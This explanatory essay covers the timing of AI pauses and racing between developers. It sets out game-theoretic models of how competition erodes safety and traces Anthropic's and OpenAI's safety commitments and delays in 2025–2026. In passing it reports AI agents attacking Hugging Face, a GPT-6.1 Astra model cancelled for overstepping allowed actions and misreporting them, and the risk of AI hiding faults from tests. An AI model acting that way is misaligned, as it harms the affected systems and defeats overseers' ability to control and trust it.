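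If early research removed only 5% of the risk a year, and people could bring AGI forward, it would be best in the model to skip all five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Hurrying is best in this case because people die while they wait and early research does little to make the launch safer, not because of overhang. At a starting risk of 80%, it would be best in the same model to keep all five years and then pause for 2.2 more years.

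Another version adds safety tests. A risky system is more likely to fail them, and people decide after each result whether to launch or keep working. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the test results instead of a fixed launch date. Bostrom warns that tests are useful only if decision-makers act on the results. Tests would also be less useful if an AI could hide its faults.

He lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a useful one later. Ignored warnings might also discredit the people who gave them, but so far this has not happened. Developers ignored the 2023 letter, and three years later some of them were asking for a slowdown themselves.

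### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's model leaves out future generations, whom Häggström and many others care about, and assumes that people mainly want long and pleasant lives for themselves. He suspects that few ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He also points out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and he would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence.

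A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that choosing whose interests count already determines the answer. By the same reasoning, the commenter said, earlier generations should have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider this view the whole truth about ethics, but thinks it may be part of a more complicated view and is worth working out separately. He also noted that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on distant generations. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction, which seems right.

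The dispute affects some of Bostrom's conclusions more than others. His advice to hurry through the early years depends heavily on counting only people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations would want to use those years for research, even if each year reduced the risk only slightly. But they could still agree that a month with an AGI to study is worth many months without one.

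Byrnes's objection is more practical, because the advice works only if developers can stop when they get there. Bostrom thinks that, at least in some scenarios, leaders will have more control over a final pause than over when AGI arrives, but Byrnes expects them to have less control than they do now. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026 as their models became more dangerous, which gives Bostrom some support. But Anthropic's delay was six weeks, and even the initial burst of progress in Bostrom's model takes more than twice as long. A pause of 1.3 years would also exceed American companies' lead over Chinese ones, which Amodei estimates at 6–12 months.

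## A model of how racing reduces caution

Competition makes it harder to pause as Bostrom recommends. It can also cause the leader to put less effort into making each model safe and to reach the critical period sooner, leaving fewer months for safety research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts both effects from a race between the United States and China.

Suppose that without rivals a company would spend 20% of its research effort on safety for 12 months. That adds up to 2.4 months of its full effort. If competition halves both the share and the time, the total falls to 0.6 months. A law that restored the 20% share would raise the total only to 1.2 months, because the company would still have lost half the time.

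### Two teams and a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of how racing reduces caution. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome, and it is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

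A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if

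*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*) × *s*,

which is the same as *s* > *d* ÷ *e*.

The leader can always answer by cutting its own safety a little, and it does better by cutting than by losing. The two teams go on like this in small steps until the follower no longer gains from undercutting. The leader's safety therefore settles at *d* ÷ *e*, or at 1 if *d* ÷ *e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

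| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the follower could win only by cutting its safety to just under 0.2. Winning that way would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it, and it already expects 0.2 from the leader's win (half of 0.4), so it has no reason to cut that far.

The leader wins in every row. The race doesn't change who builds the AI, only how dangerous it is.

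Sometimes the winner would have been better off losing. If the lead is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2, and its expected payoff is 0.2. If it could bind itself to total safety, the follower would win with a safety level of just under 0.9. The leader's expected payoff would then be about 0.45, and the follower's would rise from 0.1 to about 0.9. But something would have to hold the leader to its promise, because once the follower has settled on just under 0.9, the leader can win by cutting its own safety very slightly.

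### Rivals, capability and information

Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, the gaps between teams are usually wide, so skimping on safety seldom changes which team wins. When *μ* is close to zero, skimping determines the winner and no team takes any precautions. They also vary what the teams know. The table below applies their formulas to four cases.

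| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 2, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. When everyone's capability is public, the risk rises because the top two teams tend to be closer together. With *μ* = 2, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *μ* = 4 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

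Surprisingly, the race is safest when neither team knows anything about capabilities. In that case, if one of the two teams in the top row cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises by about five percentage points. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and those wins now carry a 10% risk of disaster, which offsets about five points, so it gains nothing by cutting. If both teams know they are almost level, however, a tiny cut decides the race, and they keep cutting until little safety is left. Teams that know they are far apart can be careful, but safety can't rise above 1, so very wide gaps don't make up for the safety lost when gaps are narrow.

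Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on enmity. At enmity 1, this public information is at least as dangerous in all the cases above. At enmity 0.5, it is safer in the bottom row.

The first column, where teams don't know their own capability, now has little practical use because AI companies constantly compare their models on public tests. The assumption was reasonable in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. The advice Armstrong and colleagues drew from the rest of the model remains more useful. They suggested favouring kinds of AI where developers gain little by taking risks, building trust between rivals, and encouraging teams to merge.

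### When small leads don't settle the race

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) made the outcome depend partly on luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning, and they found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

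This also changes the finding about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. In a very decisive race, where a slight advantage at the finish wins everything, the corner-cutting matters more. As luck plays a larger part, a small cut in safety improves a state's chances less, and publishing capabilities tends to make the race safer. The warning against sharing information therefore applies mainly to very decisive races. This helps anyone who wants rivals to slow down together, since the rivals would have to know roughly where the others stand.

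Teams can't change their capability in the 2013 model, but real developers buy much of theirs in the form of chips. In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^*β*

safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

Safety here means the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so a value of 3 is a 75% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* are constants, and *α* and *β* describe how much extra compute helps. The key parameter, *θ*, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it gets more capable, which is one way to quantify the safety cost.

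Suppose *α* and *β* are both a half, and a developer quadruples its compute for both performance and safety. Performance doubles. The extra safety compute would also double the odds of avoiding disaster, but the better performance divides them by 2^*θ*. Overall, the odds fall by half if *θ* is 2 and rise by about 40% if *θ* is 0.5.

So when two identical developers race, more expensive compute makes them safer only if *θ* is greater than *α* ÷ *β*. The same threshold determines what happens if chips get cheaper during a pause and the race then restarts. The new race would be more dangerous than the old one if *θ* is above the threshold, even if no developer's lead had changed, and safer if *θ* is below it. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does, so it is hard to say which case applies.

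In this model, a big enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its competitors can hardly compete and it can be careful. A small subsidy can reduce safety by making the race more intense. Even subsidising the more cautious developer often reduces safety if it is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the older finding about the number of teams. In its model, when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, the firms put more of it into speed and less into safety. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

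### Companies that learn as they race

T. A. Han and colleagues use evolutionary models, in which developers tend to copy strategies that have succeeded instead of working out the best one in advance. Jensen and colleagues summarise a 2021 study in which Han's group compared taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both lowered the risk under some conditions, but only taxes could hold back useful innovation.

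*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a later game by Domingos and Han in which a company advances 1 step per round if it develops safely and 1.5 if it develops unsafely. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it lasts nine on average. Over nine rounds, a company that is always unsafe covers 13.5 steps, and one that is always safe covers 9. Unsafe development always earns more within a round, but when the race ends, a company that took risks may lose everything it earned.

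In this game each company risks only its own winnings, whereas in the 2013 model one team's disaster ruins everyone. A company here therefore has more reason to be careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people still took risks when they fell behind. This fits the 2013 model, where the follower starts the undercutting. Frontier language models that played the game chose more extreme policies than people did, which would matter if companies let such models advise them on how fast to go.

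### Racing also uses up months

These models mostly leave out timing. A team in the 2013 model chooses how careful to be, but it can't choose to wait a year until researchers know more.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that choice. In its model, two players race to AGI, and the chance that the AGI is safe after a wait of *t* years is 1 − e^(−*kt*), where *k* is the speed of safety research. If *k* is 0.5, the chance is 39% after one year and 78% after three. A player who launches after one year for fear of losing therefore has half the chance of safe AGI that it would have had after three, however carefully it worked during that year.

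Gan (2026) tries to measure the time lost to racing in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their compute to put into capabilities research during the take-off, while the share for safety stays at 5%. If they race, the take-off lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a single rule sets the capabilities share at the level that is best for the three labs together, the take-off lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

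Gan explains the gap by asking how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. He measures danger as accumulated hazard, on a scale where a 75% chance of catastrophe is 1.39. The three labs together would accept the delay if it removed 0.0025, enough to make up for getting their profits later. A lab that races requires 0.0825. It requires 0.005 more because it counts only a third of the danger it creates, and another 0.075 because the delay would lower its chance of beating the others.

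In this model, delaying every lab by a year reduces the chance of catastrophe slightly more than giving safety five times as much compute. If a law raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. If a common rule instead slows all the labs by 12 months and leaves the safety share at 5%, the chance falls to 47%. The safety law does less good partly because the labs respond by racing harder, raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which offsets some of the law's benefit.

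These figures describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, then set the importance of winning so that racing labs would put half their compute into research. The model therefore assumes that rivalry is strong enough to explain the speed. It also leaves out what labs could earn by moving compute from research to customers, so it overstates the cost of going slowly. The labs' response to the safety rule probably holds despite these problems, because a company that is trying to win will use whatever freedom the rule leaves it.

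Gan finds that if every lab immediately published everything it discovered about capabilities, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. This need not contradict the 2013 finding about information, which concerned labs knowing how far their rivals had got, whereas publishing discoveries also gives rivals the means to catch up. Gan also points out that real labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the results too.

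The loss of time is awkward for people who want a short run-up. They can accept losing early months, which they think are worth little. But they also expect developers to slow down once models become dangerous, which requires the developers' rivalry to weaken just as they get close to the prize.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* how that could happen without a government. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the best AI is ahead of it. Suppose two firms' profits would each grow 20% a year if both raced and 10% if both kept pace with safety research. Racing would add ten percentage points of growth, so both firms would be better off keeping pace together if racing carried a disaster risk of more than about 10% a year.

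That alone doesn't stop either of them from trying to pull ahead. The two economists found that when the risk is low, the firms always race. At intermediate levels they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high enough, pacing is a stable outcome and racing no longer is. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

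### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In the 2013 model, some team always builds the AI. The teams choose how careful to be, but they can't collectively decide not to build it. Whether companies or countries would want to stop if they could is a separate dispute, much of it about which of two simple games from game theory best describes their situation.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would rather both stop than both race. Promises to stop are useless without enforcement, because a side that is certain its rival has stopped still gains by racing. In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races, so each mainly needs to be confident that the other will stop.

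Many people think the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called it a classic one in July 2026, when employees of the leading companies were signing the petition for tools to slow down. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that the companies closest to automating AI research feel locked into one with each other, and to a lesser extent with China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, starts from the same game. In its version, the United States and China would grow most by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other.

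Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, used made-up payoffs to show that the game depends on the danger. Building AI costs 1, and if only one side builds, it takes 10 from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of doom, which costs each side 10. The expected payoffs to one side are then:

| | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
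| You don't build | −10 | 0 |

The best choice is to do whatever the rival does, so this is a stag hunt. If the payoffs stay the same but the chance of doom is below 45%, building is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 90%, a sensible player stops even if the rival carries on.

A LessWrong post from August 2026, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, gives a more general threshold. Suppose winning is worth *W*, doom costs *D*, and nothing changes if both sides stop. If the rival has stopped, building alone pays only when the chance of doom is below

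*W* ÷ (*W* + *D*).

The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post's author notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more, and argues that, judging by the companies' own views, an agreement with China should be possible.

The threshold depends heavily on how much a leader wants to win. As one commenter pointed out, a leader who would otherwise die of old age might see superintelligence as a chance to live more or less forever. Bostrom's simplest model, which counts those extra years, puts the threshold at about 97%. A leader who thinks like that is in a prisoner's dilemma at almost any level of risk. However, a rival's safe AI might also cure ageing, which gives such a leader less reason to insist on winning.

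Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual assumptions behind the case for a US race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a race could provoke a war between great powers, and whoever builds such a powerful system might lose control of it or use it to undermine democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma and can cooperate.

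In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel and colleagues (2026) are more guarded. Their model sets a racing country's risk of catastrophe at 15% and varies the advantage of coming first. They find that a moratorium is sometimes in a country's own interest, but in *The Selfish Moratorium* they call whether the necessary conditions hold today "a separate question". By the LessWrong formula, a 15% risk makes the race a stag hunt if doom is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good.

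The best test of which game companies are in is whether they would pause if they were sure their competitors would do the same. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. An honest player in a prisoner's dilemma would have said no to the interviewer's question. Hassabis's answer is only weak evidence, though, because a company that planned to cheat would also say yes.

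*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and asks why coordination might fail even when both firms want to stop. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes beyond a certain level of danger, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. Both may race until disaster strikes if they are slow to learn that the other has stopped, or if each thinks the other is likely to be the kind of firm that never stops. Learning sooner doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

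So it can be rational to race even in a stag hunt. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) adds that people may also race when it isn't in their interest. She pictures cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Their hurry doesn't show that getting a horse first is a good idea.

Her earlier essay also describes a case where caution is best against a rival who puts everything into speed. The chance of doom from an unaligned AI is only 7%, and a player who puts everything into safety is certain to lose the race. But half the value of that player's safety work carries over to the rival, and in her model that is worth more than the chance of winning. In the 2013 model, however, one team's precautions never make another team's AI safer. In practice, how much safety work carries over depends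 on whether companies publish it and whether their rivals use it.

Even if the race is a stag hunt, that alone doesn't justify Geoffrey Irving's call for people at frontier companies to stop capabilities research. He wrote that "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma", but in a stag hunt it is still a mistake to stop while the others race on. With Grace's payoffs, stopping alone makes sense only if the chance of doom is above 90% or if stopping changes what the rival does. Irving relies partly on the second condition, since he thinks each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to follow. He has also said that the case for stopping alone isn't obvious and depends on how dangerous the situation is. In *Racing to Ruin*, rivals do follow when they can see the stop and the danger is high enough. If they expect everyone else to keep going, one company's stop may just improve their chance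 of winning.

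## What companies have done when safety cost them time

The models of racing predict that a company will cut back on safety when a rival is close behind. Until the summer of 2026, most evidence about real companies was about their promises and the time they spent on testing. Then their AI systems became alarming enough that the companies began to hold some back.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

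Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that Anthropic had to put in place once its models reached certain capabilities. A model that could help someone make biological weapons, for example, would need stronger filters against misuse and better protection against theft. If the models outgrew the safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. The promise covered deployment as well as development, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

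Anthropic hoped that the rule would make its own staff build safeguards in time and that other companies would copy it. Both hopes partly came true. In a February 2026 review, Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing it to develop better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons. It introduced the stricter level of safeguards, which includes these filters, in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require something like them by law.

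Anthropic revised the policy three times before 2026. In the first revision, in October 2024, it raised the maximum gap between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter gap made teams favour frequent tests over more thorough ones. A model that reached an early threshold for acting and copying itself without human help would face more tests, but would no longer automatically need stricter safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, and left in place its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

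Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The policy gives competition as the main reason. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still recommended strict safeguards for the whole industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One executive told *TIME*, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

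Anthropic gave other reasons in its review. It could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before laboratory trials finished. One company might also be unable to build some of the later safeguards alone. RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

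The argument about competition closely resembles the two-team model, in which a leader that insists on total safety loses the race to a less careful follower. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It gave up its promise to pause before finding out what it would lose by keeping it, and such a promise is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing puts it at a disadvantage.

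Version 3.0 did keep two narrower commitments to delay. They apply to models that could squeeze two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
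- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, where the two-team model predicts the least safety. In that situation, Anthropic may go ahead partly because other companies' models are just as dangerous. If it does, it must describe the comparison in a risk report and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. Anthropic had issued four more versions by July 2026, according to its list of revisions.

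Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. A commercial motive would explain the change as well as concern for safety would, since a promise to stop work is a risk to any company that needs investors. Anthropic barely disputes that competition mattered. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The main disagreement is about whether keeping the promise would have made the world safer.

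### Shorter tests and an exception for rivals

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework, which serves much the same purpose as Anthropic's policy. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger in the world has really changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

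The clause gives up no time by itself, but it shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards. The last condition is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI could remove most of its safeguards and still be more careful than a rival that has almost none. Since OpenAI must announce any adjustment, outsiders should at least find out when it happens.

The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangers, compared with about six months for GPT-4, released two years earlier. People familiar with the tests blamed the pressure to release models quickly. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it was confident in its methods.

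This is the most direct evidence that competition cut into safety work, though it comes mainly from anonymous sources. OpenAI's answer may also be true. Automated tests can check for known dangers in hours, and later models may need less exploration than GPT-4 did. But automation helps much less with dangers nobody has thought of, the kind a tester might discover after two months.

### OpenAI's delays in 2026

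After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to isolate its training systems better and monitor them more closely. It then resumed smaller runs under stricter controls but kept a large run on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company also slowed the release of Astra and stopped internal work that did not meet its new security requirements.

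Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not join the training pause. Only days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The simplest racing models would not predict that OpenAI would be willing to lose some time while Anthropic kept going.

But a company whose agents have just broken into another company's systems has strong legal and commercial reasons to improve its security. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another attack would have frightened investors. The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and two more GPT-6 models later that month.

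On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes two alignment tests in which the new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra. One measured whether the model did only what it was allowed to do, and the other whether it reported its actions honestly.

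Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the delayed model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the new version was better at seeing a task through, but the company had to weigh this gain against the risk that it would take unauthorised actions. Customers want an agent that doesn't give up easily, so OpenAI was holding back something it could have sold.

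Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) covered the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI went without an improved Astra for only a month or two. Anthropic had called for slower progress earlier in September but did not describe comparable delays of its own until the end of November.

There are good commercial reasons for the decision too. A model that oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did is a poor product, especially for businesses that want it to work unsupervised. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, while their companies were under pressure over misbehaving models.

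OpenAI also had reason to worry about the government. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June the Trump administration had asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and had approved access customer by customer. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Releasing a model that had failed alignment tests might have invited similar treatment.

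Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI a fair bit of credit but objected that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The case for leaving such decisions to companies is strongest when customers would notice the fault, as they probably would have with GPT-6.1 Astra. A harder test would be a model that works well for every customer but has a dangerous fault that only the company's safety staff can see.

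### What Anthropic held back

Two months later Anthropic reported delays of its own. It had paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, because its misuse filters were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei called both "costly delays" in a passage quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. He gave no end date for the pause on releases. Rojas noted that customers could still use Anthropic's existing models.

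Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Most of those already transferred came from teams that train models or make them run efficiently. Together with the six-week training delay and the 14-day waiting period, this was a bigger sacrifice than anything Anthropic had announced before. OpenAI had just released GPT-6.2 Astra.

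The timing made the delays easier for Anthropic. It announced them 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised $81 billion in the largest share sale on record. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, and Anthropic could not have known how investors would react, but the rise is a good reason to doubt that the delays cost its owners much.

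Two months earlier, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers of AI but not concerned enough to delay the share sale. Karpf, who studies politics and technology, thought that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest could not be aligned, and that nobody should therefore rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

The law could also explain part of Anthropic's decision. After June the company knew that the government could force it to withdraw a model, and releasing one with weak filters would have made that more likely. There were also rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm them, and some experts thought some of the claims were exaggerated. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay.

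The staff moves are harder to explain by self-interest. People who are good at training frontier models are scarce, customers can't see which teams they work on, and an indefinite transfer slows the company's progress for as long as it lasts. Still, better security also protects Anthropic's trade secrets, and better filters would let it start releasing models again. The size of the sacrifice depends partly on how many people remained on the teams that lost staff.

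### The charge against Anthropic and its reply

On 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, as well as people who want AI to advance faster. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November in its newsletter *AISN #86*.

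Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, some because they thought it had pushed the whole industry towards recursive self-improvement. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them.

Anthropic usually answers such criticism by saying it is running a "race to the top", and Amodei made the case again on 30 November. He argued that a company that builds AI carefully can publish its safety methods for others to use, and that its success puts pressure on competitors to adopt the same practices. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much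 more interested in the practice. He added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports this argument, but companies can copy a weaker rule as easily as a stronger one. When Anthropic dropped its promise, Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Recruitment also gives companies a reason to adopt the practices that candidates know and care about, which may leave out some of the most important ones.

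Amodei admits that although Anthropic has more influence when it is ahead, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its best practices are woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that the race to the top works to some extent from second place. The events of 2026 support this, since OpenAI paused training in August and Anthropic delayed a training run three months later. Anthropic may have had its own reasons, but a company doesn't have to be the most careful to set an example.

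The two sides are partly judging Anthropic by different standards. Amodei claims that the overall risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. The signatories charge that Anthropic is not safe, which could be true even if every other company is worse. The two claims do conflict over speed. METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before supports the charge of racing. The six-week training delay does little to answer that charge, since Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anyone defending Anthropic's overall effect would have to show that its influence on other companies' safety outweighs its contribution to the speed of the race, and nobody has measured either.

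### Judging motives from outside

Nearly everything outsiders know about why these companies slowed down comes from the companies themselves. Their admissions are more credible than their self-praise. Anthropic had little to gain by naming competition as a reason for dropping its promise, so it is probably telling the truth about that. Its claim to have given up revenue for its mission needs more support. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways that aren't obvious to outsiders.

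The public evidence is also lopsided. A company that delays a model for safety has good reason to announce it, whereas the shortened tests of 2025 became known because people talked to a newspaper. Other shortcuts may have gone unreported. Some delays may have too, but companies have much less reason to hide those.

Outside evaluators could fill some of the gaps. Anthropic has given METR and other organisations access similar to that of its employees, and they could check whether staff who moved to safety work stayed there, or whether the company resumed releases only after its filters had improved. These checks would be most informative if the company wrote down beforehand the standard its filters had to meet. Karpf objects that banking regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR cannot.

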